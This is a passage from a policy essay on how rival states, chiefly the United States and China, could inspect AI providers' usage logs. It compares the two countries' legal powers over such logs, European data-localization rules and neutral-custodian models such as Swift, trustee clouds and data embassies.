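The opinion persuaded few of the lawyers Yang consulted. Lester Ross, a partner at an American firm in Beijing, called the backdoor argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Chinese firm, said that Huawei could not refuse a request for data. That claim is compatible with everything Zhong Lun wrote about backdoors.

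Huawei also cited a review by Clifford Chance, a large London law firm, which found Zhong Lun's analysis sound. Clifford Chance was not authorized to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, from Sinopsis, a Czech project that studies Chinese influence abroad, reports that the firm's review expressly stated that it was not "a legal opinion on the application of PRC law". Sinopsis also reports that one of the two Zhong Lun authors belonged to the Communist Party. Party membership does not make a legal argument wrong, but Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk disbarment or prison, so a Beijing firm would have found it very hard to publish the opposite conclusion.

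The Chinese government supports the narrower reading with assurances about what it asks of companies. In March 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice foreign minister, acknowledged the duty to assist intelligence work but said that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" abroad. Li Keqiang, then premier, said the government "did not and will not ask Chinese companies to spy on other countries". When several countries restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, the foreign ministry said that Beijing had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would.

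These promises do not cover the most likely case, a request for data stored in China. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores its users' data there. A request for a German user's prompts would therefore concern data inside China and would be legal under Article 35. A promise about data held abroad or illegal collection could be sincere and still not protect that user.

### Donald Clarke's answer

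The best-known reply to Huawei's lawyers came from Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University. In a March 2019 paper, he criticized Zhong Lun's reading of the statutes, but he mainly argued that the statutes do not limit what the state can demand. Officials, including those in provincial and local governments, can threaten a company's licenses, loans, contracts or executives without citing any law.

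Clarke argues that the safeguards in Articles 8, 19 and 27 would protect a company only if somebody could enforce them against the security services, and he does not think Chinese courts can. He told Reynolds for *US Legal Expert*, an article on the dispute, that the courts are "an arm of the state" and that the party does not accept that any institution can be independent of its leadership. He also said that officials in Beijing can tell a Chinese parent company what to make its German subsidiary do, whatever law the subsidiary must obey. Carlsson reaches the same conclusion about subsidiaries from the text, since nothing in the intelligence law prevents it from covering a whole Chinese corporate group. The American test of "possession, custody, or control" also follows ownership across borders.

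Huawei sent the FCC a commissioned rebuttal arguing that China's administrative litigation law would let the company sue if officials forced it to install spyware, and citing a public directory of millions of cases in which firms had challenged official acts. Chinese companies do sue government bodies over matters such as land, permits and fines, and sometimes win. But the same law excludes acts of state in fields such as defense and foreign affairs, and the Supreme People's Court has told judges not to hear challenges to what the police and state security do under the criminal procedure law. The cases are therefore weak evidence that a company could challenge an intelligence request in court.

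American judges have not consistently shared Clarke's view of Chinese courts. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Rule by Law* (2023), Clarke described his study of cases in which American judges had to assess Chinese courts. In 60 of these, a defendant asked for a lawsuit to be dismissed on the grounds that China was the better place to hear it, and judges agreed 37% of the time. In 16 others, a party tried to enforce a Chinese judgment, and six of these attempts succeeded. Clarke thinks the judges relied on thin evidence and on each other's precedents. The cases were also mostly private disputes, in which a Chinese court can be fair without having to refuse the security services.

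If the wording of Article 7 matters as little as Clarke argues, those who use the argument against China cannot also cite the article as proof of danger, as American officials do, and repealing it would change nothing. Several critics of Beijing accept this. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, describes the law as codifying existing practice, and Sinopsis observes that governments cite the statute partly because it is easier than explaining the political system or releasing secret evidence. Daum and Clarke are therefore closer than they first appear, since both locate the state's power over companies outside the intelligence law and differ mainly over how much attention the text deserves.

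If Clarke is right, the distinction between reading a log and falsifying it gives an inspecting state little reassurance. An American company could refuse an unlawful order to falsify its log and expect a court to consider its objection. On Clarke's view, a Chinese provider has no such protection, and only the state's self-restraint prevents an order to remove entries. This difference matters less when 100 entries are quietly removed, which would be easy in either country.

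### What has happened in practice

Few actual demands for data are documented, and both sides rely on assumptions about the rest. The best-documented case dates from 2005, when a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo, an American company, had provided information about his emails. The case shows that foreign ownership did not protect a user whose records the Chinese police could reach.

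Yang found no public example of a company that had refused such a request and stayed in the country. An unnamed partner at a Chinese law firm told her that there was no way to challenge one in court, and contrasted this with Microsoft's court fight over the emails in Dublin. Zhong Lun's spokesperson replied that such cases were rare, so the lack of a published precedent was normal. The lack of public examples could mean that companies never refuse or that they seldom receive a request worth refusing, and the secrecy duty would keep outsiders from knowing which.

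Searches for sabotage have produced little public evidence. Priscilla Moriuchi, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency, said that she and her colleagues looked for backdoors planted by Chinese intelligence in Huawei's products and never found any, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US likely exaggerated Huawei threat, security experts say*. This counts against the more dramatic claims about Huawei but has little bearing on AI logs, because an agency that can ask a provider for its records doesn't need a backdoor.

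The most detailed findings about a Chinese AI provider come from South Korea. DeepSeek's app became available there in January 2025, and the Personal Information Protection Commission soon began an inspection. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February. In April the commission reported that the company had sent personal data to firms in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent. ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent* quotes an official as saying that one of these firms, Volcano Engine, received the text of users' prompts. Volcano Engine is the cloud business of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company.

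DeepSeek said it had used the service to fix security weaknesses and improve the app, and had blocked prompt transfers since April 10, according to The Asia Business Daily and The Express Tribune's *South Korea accuses China's DeepSeek of transferring data without consent*. The commission advised it to delete the prompts already sent and appoint a representative in South Korea. If DeepSeek accepted the advice within 10 days, the advice would have the force of a formal order and DeepSeek would have to report on its compliance within 60 days, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek accepted part of the advice and resumed downloads on April 28, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The database Digital Policy Alert lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

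None of these findings shows that the Chinese government received any prompts. An official also pointed out that ChatGPT sends Korean users' data abroad, and that DeepSeek's fault was failing to inform users and obtain their consent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). But the case does show that a second company, Volcano Engine, held prompts without users' knowledge until a regulator investigated. A state inspecting DeepSeek's own log might not have known that Volcano Engine had data to compare it with. Deleting that second copy protects users, but it would also have deprived inspectors of a possible check on DeepSeek's log.

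European regulators focused more on Chinese law. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek in January 2025 after the company told it that European rules did not apply. That June, Berlin's commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful, arguing that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data had equivalent protection in China, where the authorities have extensive rights of access. Her argument relied on the existence of those rights and did not depend on evidence that anyone had used them. Ireland's regulator had taken a similar approach when it fined TikTok €530 million. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a court upheld the fine in June 2026.

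Beijing has the same fear about logs held by American companies. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, reported that in September 2026 China's internet regulator was investigating the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic. A regulator that investigates domestic companies for this would probably not let them give logs to foreign inspectors without explicit permission from China's leadership.

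### American and Chinese powers compared

The table covers the powers most likely to apply to a usage log. For China, it lists the powers provided by statute, but in Clarke's view officials can demand more than the statutes provide.

| Power | Who authorizes it | Who can contest it | What stays secret | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US search warrant for the contents of an account | A judge, on probable cause | The provider, before a judge; the customer, if told | The warrant, while a court order bars the provider from telling the customer | Data the provider controls in any country |
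| US directive under Section 702 | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence; a court approves the general procedures, not each target | The provider, before a secret court | The directive and the targets; the government publishes an estimated total of targets | Foreigners abroad, through providers under American jurisdiction |
| China's National Intelligence Law, Articles 7, 14 and 16 | The intelligence agencies, under internal approval rules | Anyone may complain of abuse to the authorities; no procedure for asking a court to cancel a request | Any intelligence secrets the company learns, with no stated time limit | Agencies may work abroad; lawyers dispute whether the duty binds foreign subsidiaries |
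| China's Data Security Law, Article 35 | The police or state security, after approval by a body the article does not name | The article contains no procedure | The article contains no duty to tell the customer or publish totals | Clear for data in China; untested in public for data a subsidiary holds abroad |
| China's Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | The police or state security; the article mentions no separate approval | The article contains no procedure | The article contains no duty to tell the customer or publish totals | Networks in mainland China |
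| China's Counter-Espionage Law | The head of a city-level or higher state security office | Anyone may complain of abuse to the authorities; no known case of a court blocking a demand | Counter-espionage secrets the company learns | Clear for companies in China; a parent could pass demands on to its subsidiaries |

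## The case for keeping logs inside national borders

A government that accepts either objection can address it without the rival's cooperation. It can require providers to store the logs of its citizens and agencies inside the country, under a local operator, where a foreign court or intelligence service would have more trouble reaching them.

A trade ministry that drafts its negotiating positions with an AI model has good reason to want its logs kept inside the country. A foreign government that read the prompts would learn what the ministry plans to concede, and even from a log without text it could tell which office had suddenly started working at night. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed regulation, is partly a response to a second worry, that a decision made abroad could interrupt the service. Three non-European companies control more than 70%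 of Europe's cloud market.

Governments also want their own police and regulators to have access to logs, though they publicize this motive less. India's central bank stated it openly in 2018, when it ordered payment companies to store their data only in India because it wanted "unfettered supervisory access".

### Storage, keys and ownership

The weakest form of localization fixes only where the servers are. The company that runs them can still be foreign, and its engineers can log in from another continent. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems, supervised by American escorts who often lacked the skills to judge what the engineers typed. Microsoft then ended the practice. US law can also compel a company under US jurisdiction to hand over a log it controls, even if the log is stored in Frankfurt.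 An earlier European Commission scale rated a cloud service one step above "no sovereignty" if EU law formally applied to it but had limited practical effect.

A stricter form adds encryption keys that only the customer or a local body holds. A foreign parent company ordered to hand over logs can then produce only encrypted data. This works well for stored files and old log entries, but whoever runs the model could still copy each readable prompt as it arrives.

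The strictest form of localization requires a provider free of foreign ownership and control. A foreign court then has no parent company it can order to hand over the logs, although it may still have jurisdiction over the provider if the provider does business in that court's country.

### China's rules and France's certificate

China's localization rules are narrower than is often assumed. The Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and telecoms networks, to store personal information and "important data" in mainland China. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 extends the duty to state bodies and companies that handle large amounts of personal information. Other companies may send data abroad within limits that the internet regulator relaxed in March 2024. They now need a government security assessment if they have exported the personal information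 of more than a million people, or sensitive information about more than 10,000, since January 1 of the current year. Exporting any amount of important data also requires an assessment.

For AI logs, market access matters at least as much as these thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and a company must satisfy Chinese regulators before it offers a chatbot to the public there. Chinese companies therefore already hold most logs of ordinary Chinese AI use.

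France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certifies cloud services under a standard called SecNumCloud. The 2022 version requires the provider to have its headquarters in the EU and to store and process customer data there. Non-European shareholders may each own at most 24% of the company, and at most 39% together. French government bodies must use certified services, or equivalent ones, for their most sensitive data. The rules concern the company more than its software. In December 2025 ANSSI certified S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology but is a subsidiary of the French defense group Thales.

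### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026. The act extends ideas that France had tested with SecNumCloud, according to *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Governments would assess the risks of each public service and buy cloud computing for it at one of four levels. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria.

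| Level | Providers under foreign control | Staff | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, unless their home state makes them report software flaws to it before anyone is known to have exploited them | Support may come from outside the EU | Self-assessment |
| 2 | Allowed, if they can prevent foreign access to customer data and foreign disruption of the service | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires it | Independent audit |
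| 3 | Allowed only from countries the Commission has approved | EU citizens in the EU | Independent audit |
| 4 | Excluded | EU citizens in the EU | Independent audit and a stricter cybersecurity certificate |

These rules cover usage logs, because the annexes define data derived from a service to include records of who used it, when, and for which functions. Auditors would ask for the street address of the log storage, and the cryptographic material that runs the service would have to be in the EU too. But "customer" here means a public body, so the rules would cover a German ministry's prompts but not a private individual's.

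Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reported that no American provider could legally meet the standards, but under the annexes American-owned companies could qualify at level 1 and perhaps at level 2. Level 2 would be hard for a hosted AI model, because the provider would have to show that the US government could not access prompts that the provider's own machines must read. Level 3 is open only to countries that, among other things, cannot make a provider enforce their sanctions in conflict with European law, and the United States would probably fail that test. Chinese-owned providers would probably fail at level 1, because a 2021 Chinese rule requires technology companies to report software flaws to a ministry within two days.

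The act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament's research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as in progress on November 18. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have an equal say in it. Parliament has a draft report, but the Council does not appear to have published a position. The rules would apply a year after the act enters into force, so they cannot bind anyone before the end of 2027.

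Industry's main argument against the act is its cost. Peters (2026), in *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag*, publicized a study by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, that put the cost at €115 billion over ten years. The Commission's highest estimate was €18 billion. The study was commissioned by the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta (Slashdot, *US Tech Giants Warn Europe*, 2026).

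Who funded the study is a reason to read its estimate closely, and most of that estimate depends on one assumption. Article 31 would let the Commission extend the rules to private companies in essential sectors such as banking and energy. The study attributes €80 billion to such an extension, assuming it covers a quarter of those companies' essential computing. Without the extension, the estimate falls to about €35 billion, still roughly twice the Commission's highest figure. The extension is a real possibility, though. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that European telecoms operators, who otherwise welcome the act, are uneasy about the extension.

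### The American complaint about trade

American critics regard the act as protectionism. Jordan Heiber, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that it confuses whether a vendor can give customers control with where the vendor is headquartered, and calls the result "good old-fashioned industrial policy to benefit national champions". Rubio's November cable shows the same concern about lost contracts.

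The complaint has some merit. The Commission openly wants European providers to gain market share. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, asks in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026) whether wealth or safety comes first when the two conflict. A rule that judged providers only by who could read the data would not need to mention market share.

But US policy weakens the objection. The US trade agreement with Mexico and Canada forbids members to make companies use local servers, yet it exempts government procurement, the European act's main subject. The Pentagon's contract rules have for years required cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States unless an official agrees otherwise. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) criticizes the act from the other side, finding it too weak and more likely to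 preserve the present market than to open it to European alternatives.

### What localization does for an inspecting state

If localization works perfectly, nobody outside state A can read the logs that A's providers hold. A's secrets are then safer, but rival state B has learned nothing about A's conduct and has lost several ways to find out.

A state has only partial power over a log that a foreign company keeps abroad. Apple's Chinese users had this protection until 2018, when the company moved their iCloud accounts to servers run by a firm owned by the Guizhou provincial government and began keeping the encryption keys in China. Chinese police could then ask for the data without going through the American legal system. If an AI log were moved home in the same way, nobody abroad would have a second copy to compare it with.

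Stricter localization makes this worse for B. Local control of encryption keys shuts out the foreign parent company. Local ownership removes foreign directors and auditors, and a citizenship rule for staff removes the foreign engineer who might have noticed that 100 entries were missing. Excluding these people protects A from possible spies but also deprives B of possible witnesses.

Keeping logs inside national borders can help a state when attackers from a rival state rent a model from one of its providers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations. Because the records were held in the United States, the US government could obtain them without an agreement with China. But a state that knows this will tell its hackers to use a domestic model, and China has no more reason to accept an American company's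 log as proof than the United States has to accept a Chinese company's.

### Sending an American log to Beijing

B therefore still needs A's provider to hand over its log, which would be illegal or close to it in most places. Suppose A is the United States, B is China, and an American provider is willing to send Beijing its monthly log of 10 million requests, including their text.

The Stored Communications Act prohibits the services it covers from disclosing the contents of communications unless an exception applies. One exception covers requests from foreign governments that have an executive agreement with the United States, which China does not have. Another is customer consent, which a provider could try to write into its terms of service. Hospitals, banks and federal agencies would refuse those terms, so the log would lack their entries. Foreign customers are most alarmed by the argument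 that the act does not cover a provider that reads prompts for its own purposes. If a court accepted that argument, the prohibition would not apply to such a provider, and its log would be easier to share.

For the rest of the log, the act restricts a provider from volunteering customer records to a "governmental entity", which it defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. A provider could therefore volunteer account names, times and token counts to the Chinese government, though it would normally need a legal order to give them to the FBI.

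The Justice Department narrowed that gap with its bulk-data rule, which took effect in April 2025. The rule bans or restricts commercial deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data. Its thresholds include health data on more than 10,000 people and linked personal identifiers for more than 100,000. If 300,000 Americans had sent the 10 million requests, the log could easily exceed both. Removing names or encrypting the file would not exempt it.

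Handing over logs for free for arms control is not obviously a commercial deal, so the provider might have a defense. Few companies would rely on that defense when a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. Export controls are another obstacle, because a prompt containing restricted missile or chip designs may need a license before it can go to China.

### Sending a Chinese log to Washington

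If the logs were stored in China, Article 36 of the Data Security Law would forbid organizations there to give them to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The maximum fine is 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing to help China's own police under Article 35. A treaty inspectorate might count as neither a court nor a law enforcement body, but China's data export rules would still apply. A log with prompts from several hundred thousand people would very probably contain sensitive information about more than 10,000 of them, so it would need a security assessment before export.

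The secrecy law is a harder obstacle. Since its revision in 2024, it has also required state bodies to protect "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but whose release would harm their work. An official's prompts could contain either kind. Information can also become secret later. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the sale of a database about China's oil industry, which the authorities had reportedly classified only after the sale. An American inspector would want to know whether a log could be classified months after it was recorded.

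Chinese and American officials would each insist on screening their own country's logs for secrets before the logs went abroad. Screening is legitimate, but it also provides a good opportunity to tamper, because the other country's inspectors could not tell whether a deletion protected a secret or hid a breach.

### European customers in the log

Some of the requests would come from people in Europe, whose data would also fall under a third set of laws. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets European authorities recognize a foreign order to hand over personal data only if it rests on an international agreement between the requesting country and the EU or a member state, though a transfer may still have other legal grounds. Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal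 data held in the EU where that would conflict with European law. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply only with a specific, reasoned order that a foreign court can review.

The EU would not be a party to a treaty between Washington and Beijing. The two countries could leave European customers out of the log, but an intelligence agency in either country could then evade inspection by opening an account through a front company in Dublin. The Cloud and AI Development Act would add another barrier. At levels 2 to 4, data generated by using the service could not leave the EU "in any case", so inspectors would have to come to Europe to read it.

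### What a treaty or statute would have to change

Several of these laws already allow for a treaty. Article 36 refers to agreements that China has joined, and the American bulk-data rule exempts transfers that an international agreement requires or authorizes. The Stored Communications Act has no such general exemption, and the president could not create one just by signing an agreement. Congress would have to add one, or the Senate would have to approve a treaty that took effect directly as American law.

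A statute that forced American providers to hand over prompts would also face a constitutional objection, because the Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches. Congress faced a similar problem with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors enter private factories. The 1998 law implementing the convention provides for a warrant when an owner refuses entry. It also allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Senate had already barred samples from leaving the United States for analysis as a condition of ratification. Similar limits in a log agreement would let A withhold the entries that B most wanted to see.

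China would need to approve all monthly deliveries in advance, so that officials could not block one by failing to sign a form. It would also have to exempt the provider's staff and the foreign inspectors from its secrecy and counter-espionage laws for work under the treaty, and agree not to classify log entries after delivery. Both countries would need laws that require prompt text to be kept for at least a year and make it a crime to falsify a log meant for the other country.

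The screening clause would be the hardest to draft. One workable rule would require the provider to replace each withheld entry with a numbered placeholder showing the time and the legal ground for withholding it. The rule would also cap the number of placeholders per month. If A withheld 2,000 of its 10 million entries, B would at least know the size of the gap and could demand an explanation. But the provider's own software would number the entries, under A's law and on A's territory, and a request that was never numbered would leave no placeholder.

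## The case for a neutral custodian

Any entry in A's log, including a numbered placeholder, is more useful to B if A cannot change it later. Supporters of a neutral custodian would have A's and B's providers deposit their logs, or copies, with a body that neither state controls. The custodian would keep the entries for an agreed period and answer questions about them under rules both states had accepted.

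### What a custodian would add

Suppose A's provider sends its entries to the custodian every hour, which in the example means about 14,000 requests at a time. If B suffers an attack in June and traces its preparation to January, A can't remove evidence from the custodian's copy of the January log, which was deposited five months earlier. To hide anything, A would have had to act before that hour's deposit, when it didn't yet know what B would ask about. The entries would also remain available after the provider deleted its own copies on schedule. In a crisis A could halt new deposits, but it could not take back the old ones.

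A custodian also eases the conflict between B's need to check the text and A's need to protect it. If B needs to know whether any of 10 million prompts concerned its power grid, the custodian could search them and give B only the matches. It could also keep B's search terms from A.

Storage would cost very little. If a request and its answer average 2,000 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes of text, a month's logs would take up roughly 80 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

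In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the defense magazine *War on the Rocks*, Daley (2026) outlines a custodian for a related purpose. Under the agreement he imagines, the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computing. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to produce tamper-evident records. A "jointly governed technical secretariat" would receive these records or reports based on them, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request access when the evidence suggested a breach. The two states would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences.

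Usage logs would be harder for such a secretariat to handle than Daley's records, which cover the use of chips in training. A very large training run needs chips and electricity that the secretariat can look for, whereas the 100 forbidden requests in the example would use no noticeable amount of either. What people typed is also far more sensitive than a record that 20,000 chips ran for a month. Joint governance would still be just as useful for logs, because neither government could dismiss the staff or rewrite the search rules alone. But either could probably block a decision unless the agreement let the secretariat run routine searches without a vote.

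### A company in a third country

The simplest custodian is a company in a third country that stores the log under contract. Its home state could order it to disclose the log, and so could other countries where it does business. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* (Schwartz, 2018) cites a case in which an American appeals court enforced a subpoena against a Canadian bank with branches in the United States. The bank kept the records in the Bahamas, where the law forbade their disclosure. A Swiss or Singaporean custodian would have to stay out of the American market to be safe from such orders.

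Swift, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has faced a dispute of this kind. It used to process every message in both a European and an American center, so that none would be lost if one center failed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used administrative subpoenas to obtain records from the American center so it could trace terrorist finance. Europeans learned of this from the American press in 2006. According to Pinsent Masons' *SWIFT will stop some US processing in 2009*, European, Swiss and Belgian data protection authorities found that Swift had broken the law by supplying the data without informing bank customers. The Belgian authority reversed its finding in 2008.

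Swift decided to build a center in Switzerland and divide its network. According to Swift (2010), from January 2010 it processed and stored messages sent within its European zone only in its European and Swiss centers, where any legal request would have to follow European or Swiss procedures. Jean-Louis Bruguière, a former French anti-terrorism judge, had warned that the move might seriously weaken the American program, according to Agence Europe's *Moving SWIFT to Switzerland creates a problem* (2009).

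The United States went without the European records for about seven months. The European Parliament rejected an interim agreement in February 2010, but a revised one took effect on August 1. Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* explains that the revised agreement requires the company to answer binding requests for data in its EU center, except data on payments within the European system for euro transfers.

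The Americans got their access back on stricter terms. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each request for data, overseers monitor the searches, and the US Treasury must delete unextracted data within five years. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) reports an average of 828 searches a month between December 2018 and November 2021 and describes the safeguards as broadly satisfactory.

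This is a fairly encouraging precedent for a log custodian. Moving the records ended a power Washington had used alone and replaced it with a procedure both sides had negotiated. But the EU also benefited from the searches, since almost half of the resulting leads went to Europol and member states. A's only benefit from letting B search its log would be the right to search B's in return. The dispute was also entirely about who could read the records, so it did not test whether Swift could keep a government from altering them.

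Swift's later history shows that a custodian can yield to a government without a court order. In 2012 it cut off Iranian banks because an EU regulation required it to. In November 2018 it suspended several of them again, just after the United States restored sanctions on Iran, even though EU law at the time forbade European companies to comply with those sanctions. Swift said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. A government with that much influence over a custodian's business could probably also get it to suspend log deliveries to a rival.

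A rival could also secretly own the custodian. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. Many of them wanted protection from the great powers' eavesdropping and trusted a supplier from a neutral country. In February 2020 *The Washington Post* and German and Swiss broadcasters revealed that the American and West German intelligence services had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993.

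Crypto AG is an imperfect precedent because it held no records for anyone, but its customers relied on Swiss neutrality much as A and B would. The Soviet Union and China never bought its machines because they suspected its Western ties. Beijing would presumably be at least as wary of a Swiss log custodian today, and would want to examine its owners, engineers and software. Companies distrusted for their nationality still try this remedy. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus firm, moved customer data to Switzerland, and TikTok had the American company Oracle guard its American users' data.

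### A trustee that holds the keys

Rival states could rely less on the custodian if one party stored the log and another controlled who could read it. Microsoft did this for European customers who feared American court orders and surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures. Its German cloud kept their data in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, acted as trustee, controlled access to the data centers and held the only encryption keys.

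Microsoft's software ran the service, but its engineers had to ask T-Systems before they touched customer data. T-Systems checked each request, supervised the work and ended their access when they finished. Schwartz concluded that even after the CLOUD Act, Microsoft would have a strong argument that it controlled only unreadable data. American investigators would then have to approach T-Systems, which would answer under German law. German authorities could still compel T-Systems directly, and its parent company's large American business might give a US court some leverage.

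No court ruled on the arrangement before Microsoft closed it. The company stopped taking new customers in August 2018 and scheduled the closure for October 29, 2021. Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany* cites changes in customers' needs and recommends its new German data centers, which are fully connected to its global network and offer "market competitive pricing". The trustee cloud lacked some of the services available on Microsoft's global cloud, so customers were apparently unwilling to give up features and pay more for legal protection. According to Deutsche Telekom's *Data protection and data stewardship in Microsoft online services*, the trustee model is no longer possible on Microsoft's global platform.

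The closure is not strong evidence against a log custodian, because a treaty body would not have to attract customers, and storing old entries is much simpler than running a full cloud service. But A's provider could abandon a voluntary arrangement, as Microsoft did, so the treaty would have to require deposits and fund them.

B could keep an encrypted copy of the log while the trustee held only the key. A could not alter B's copy, B could not read it without the trustee's help, and a thief would have to steal from both. But if A persuaded the trustee to destroy the key, B would be left with 80 gigabytes of unreadable data for every month of the agreement. A would have to accept that B might store the encrypted copy for decades and read all of it if the encryption ever failed.

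### Data embassies

A treaty can put stored data beyond the reach of the host country's courts and police. Estonia did this after cyberattacks in 2007, which it blamed on Russia, exposed its dependence on digital services. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg for a data embassy, a room of servers from which the Estonian state could keep working if it lost its systems at home. The servers hold Estonia's land, population and business registers and its official gazette, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*.

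The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill by which Luxembourg's parliament approved the agreement with Estonia, includes the agreement's full text. Article 3 makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's authorities may not search or seize them, and no official may enter without Estonia's approval. The treaty presumes that approval in a fire or other dangerous emergency. Article 6 treats the data as Estonian state archives and makes them inviolable too. Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg must then hand the archives only to an authorized Estonian representative.

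Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that the country's data center in Luxembourg is "our territory, our jurisdiction". His claim goes further than the treaty, which is governed by international and EU law, with Luxembourg's law filling the gaps. The Luxembourg government says the data center is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations does not apply to it. Estonia wanted a separate treaty because it was unclear whether the convention covered servers, and Laura Kask, who worked on the project, says in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first to test the question in court.

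Estonia and Luxembourg are close partners in the EU and NATO, and no public dispute appears to have tested the immunity. Other hosts may offer weaker protection. A Saudi draft law would let foreign governments run data centers under their own law and would make the data inviolable, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*. But Pinsent Masons notes that nothing in the draft may prejudice the kingdom's national security or sovereignty. A host that can decide for itself when its security is at stake can probably still enter the data center. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* warns that such projects risk being "all form, no substance".

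Data embassies have a more basic problem as a model for log custody, because they protect the owner of the data from the host. Estonia can enter its server room and change the data whenever it likes. If A kept its log in a data embassy in Luxembourg, A's secrets would be safe, but B would have no more reason to trust the log. A and B would need a room that neither they nor the host could enter alone. They would also need a different termination rule, because returning the archives to their owner would let A reclaim the evidence by giving notice. The two-year notice period would be worth copying, because it would give B time to finish its searches.

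### An international organization

International organizations already have the strongest legal protection for records. Under the 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations, the UN's archives and all documents "belonging to it or held by it" are inviolable wherever they are. The words "held by it" would matter for a usage log because they would cover a log that the provider still owned. If a similar rule covered Daley's secretariat, no court in a country that had accepted the rule could order the secretariat to produce the log unless it waived its immunity.

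Immunity doesn't protect against spies on the secretariat's staff. Any Chinese employees would still have a duty to assist their country's intelligence work under Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, and Washington might pressure American employees. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq, without the UN's knowledge, as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. The Security Council replaced the inspection body that December. A and B could require one employee from each side to be present whenever anyone opens the log, which would make secret reading or deletion harder but would also slow down searches in a crisis.

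Hackers would be the greater danger, because a custodian serving several countries would hold prompts from all their providers in one place. A year of the log in the example is just under a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A state outside the agreement would have a strong motive to steal the log, and could learn more about A and B from it than either had agreed to show the other.

Hackers have already targeted neutral bodies. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which depends on its neutrality to work in wars, announced that hackers had accessed personal data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

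Daley adds that a state must consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future AI systems as well as present ones. Even a series of totals could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. He wants monitoring systems to release the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible. Designers would test how much extra information repeated questions could reveal, the secretariat would keep data only for a limited time, and the inspected state could verify what the secretariat had collected, kept and disclosed.

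These safeguards would reduce the benefits of custody for B. A short retention period would destroy old entries that B might need in June. And if A can audit every disclosure, A can work out what B has been searching for. The agreement could delay A's audit by, say, six months, but A would have to trust the custodian in the meantime. Daley expects such trade-offs to recur, because a state that fears espionage restricts its data, and the resulting uncertainty leads its rival to demand more access.

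### Copies for everyone

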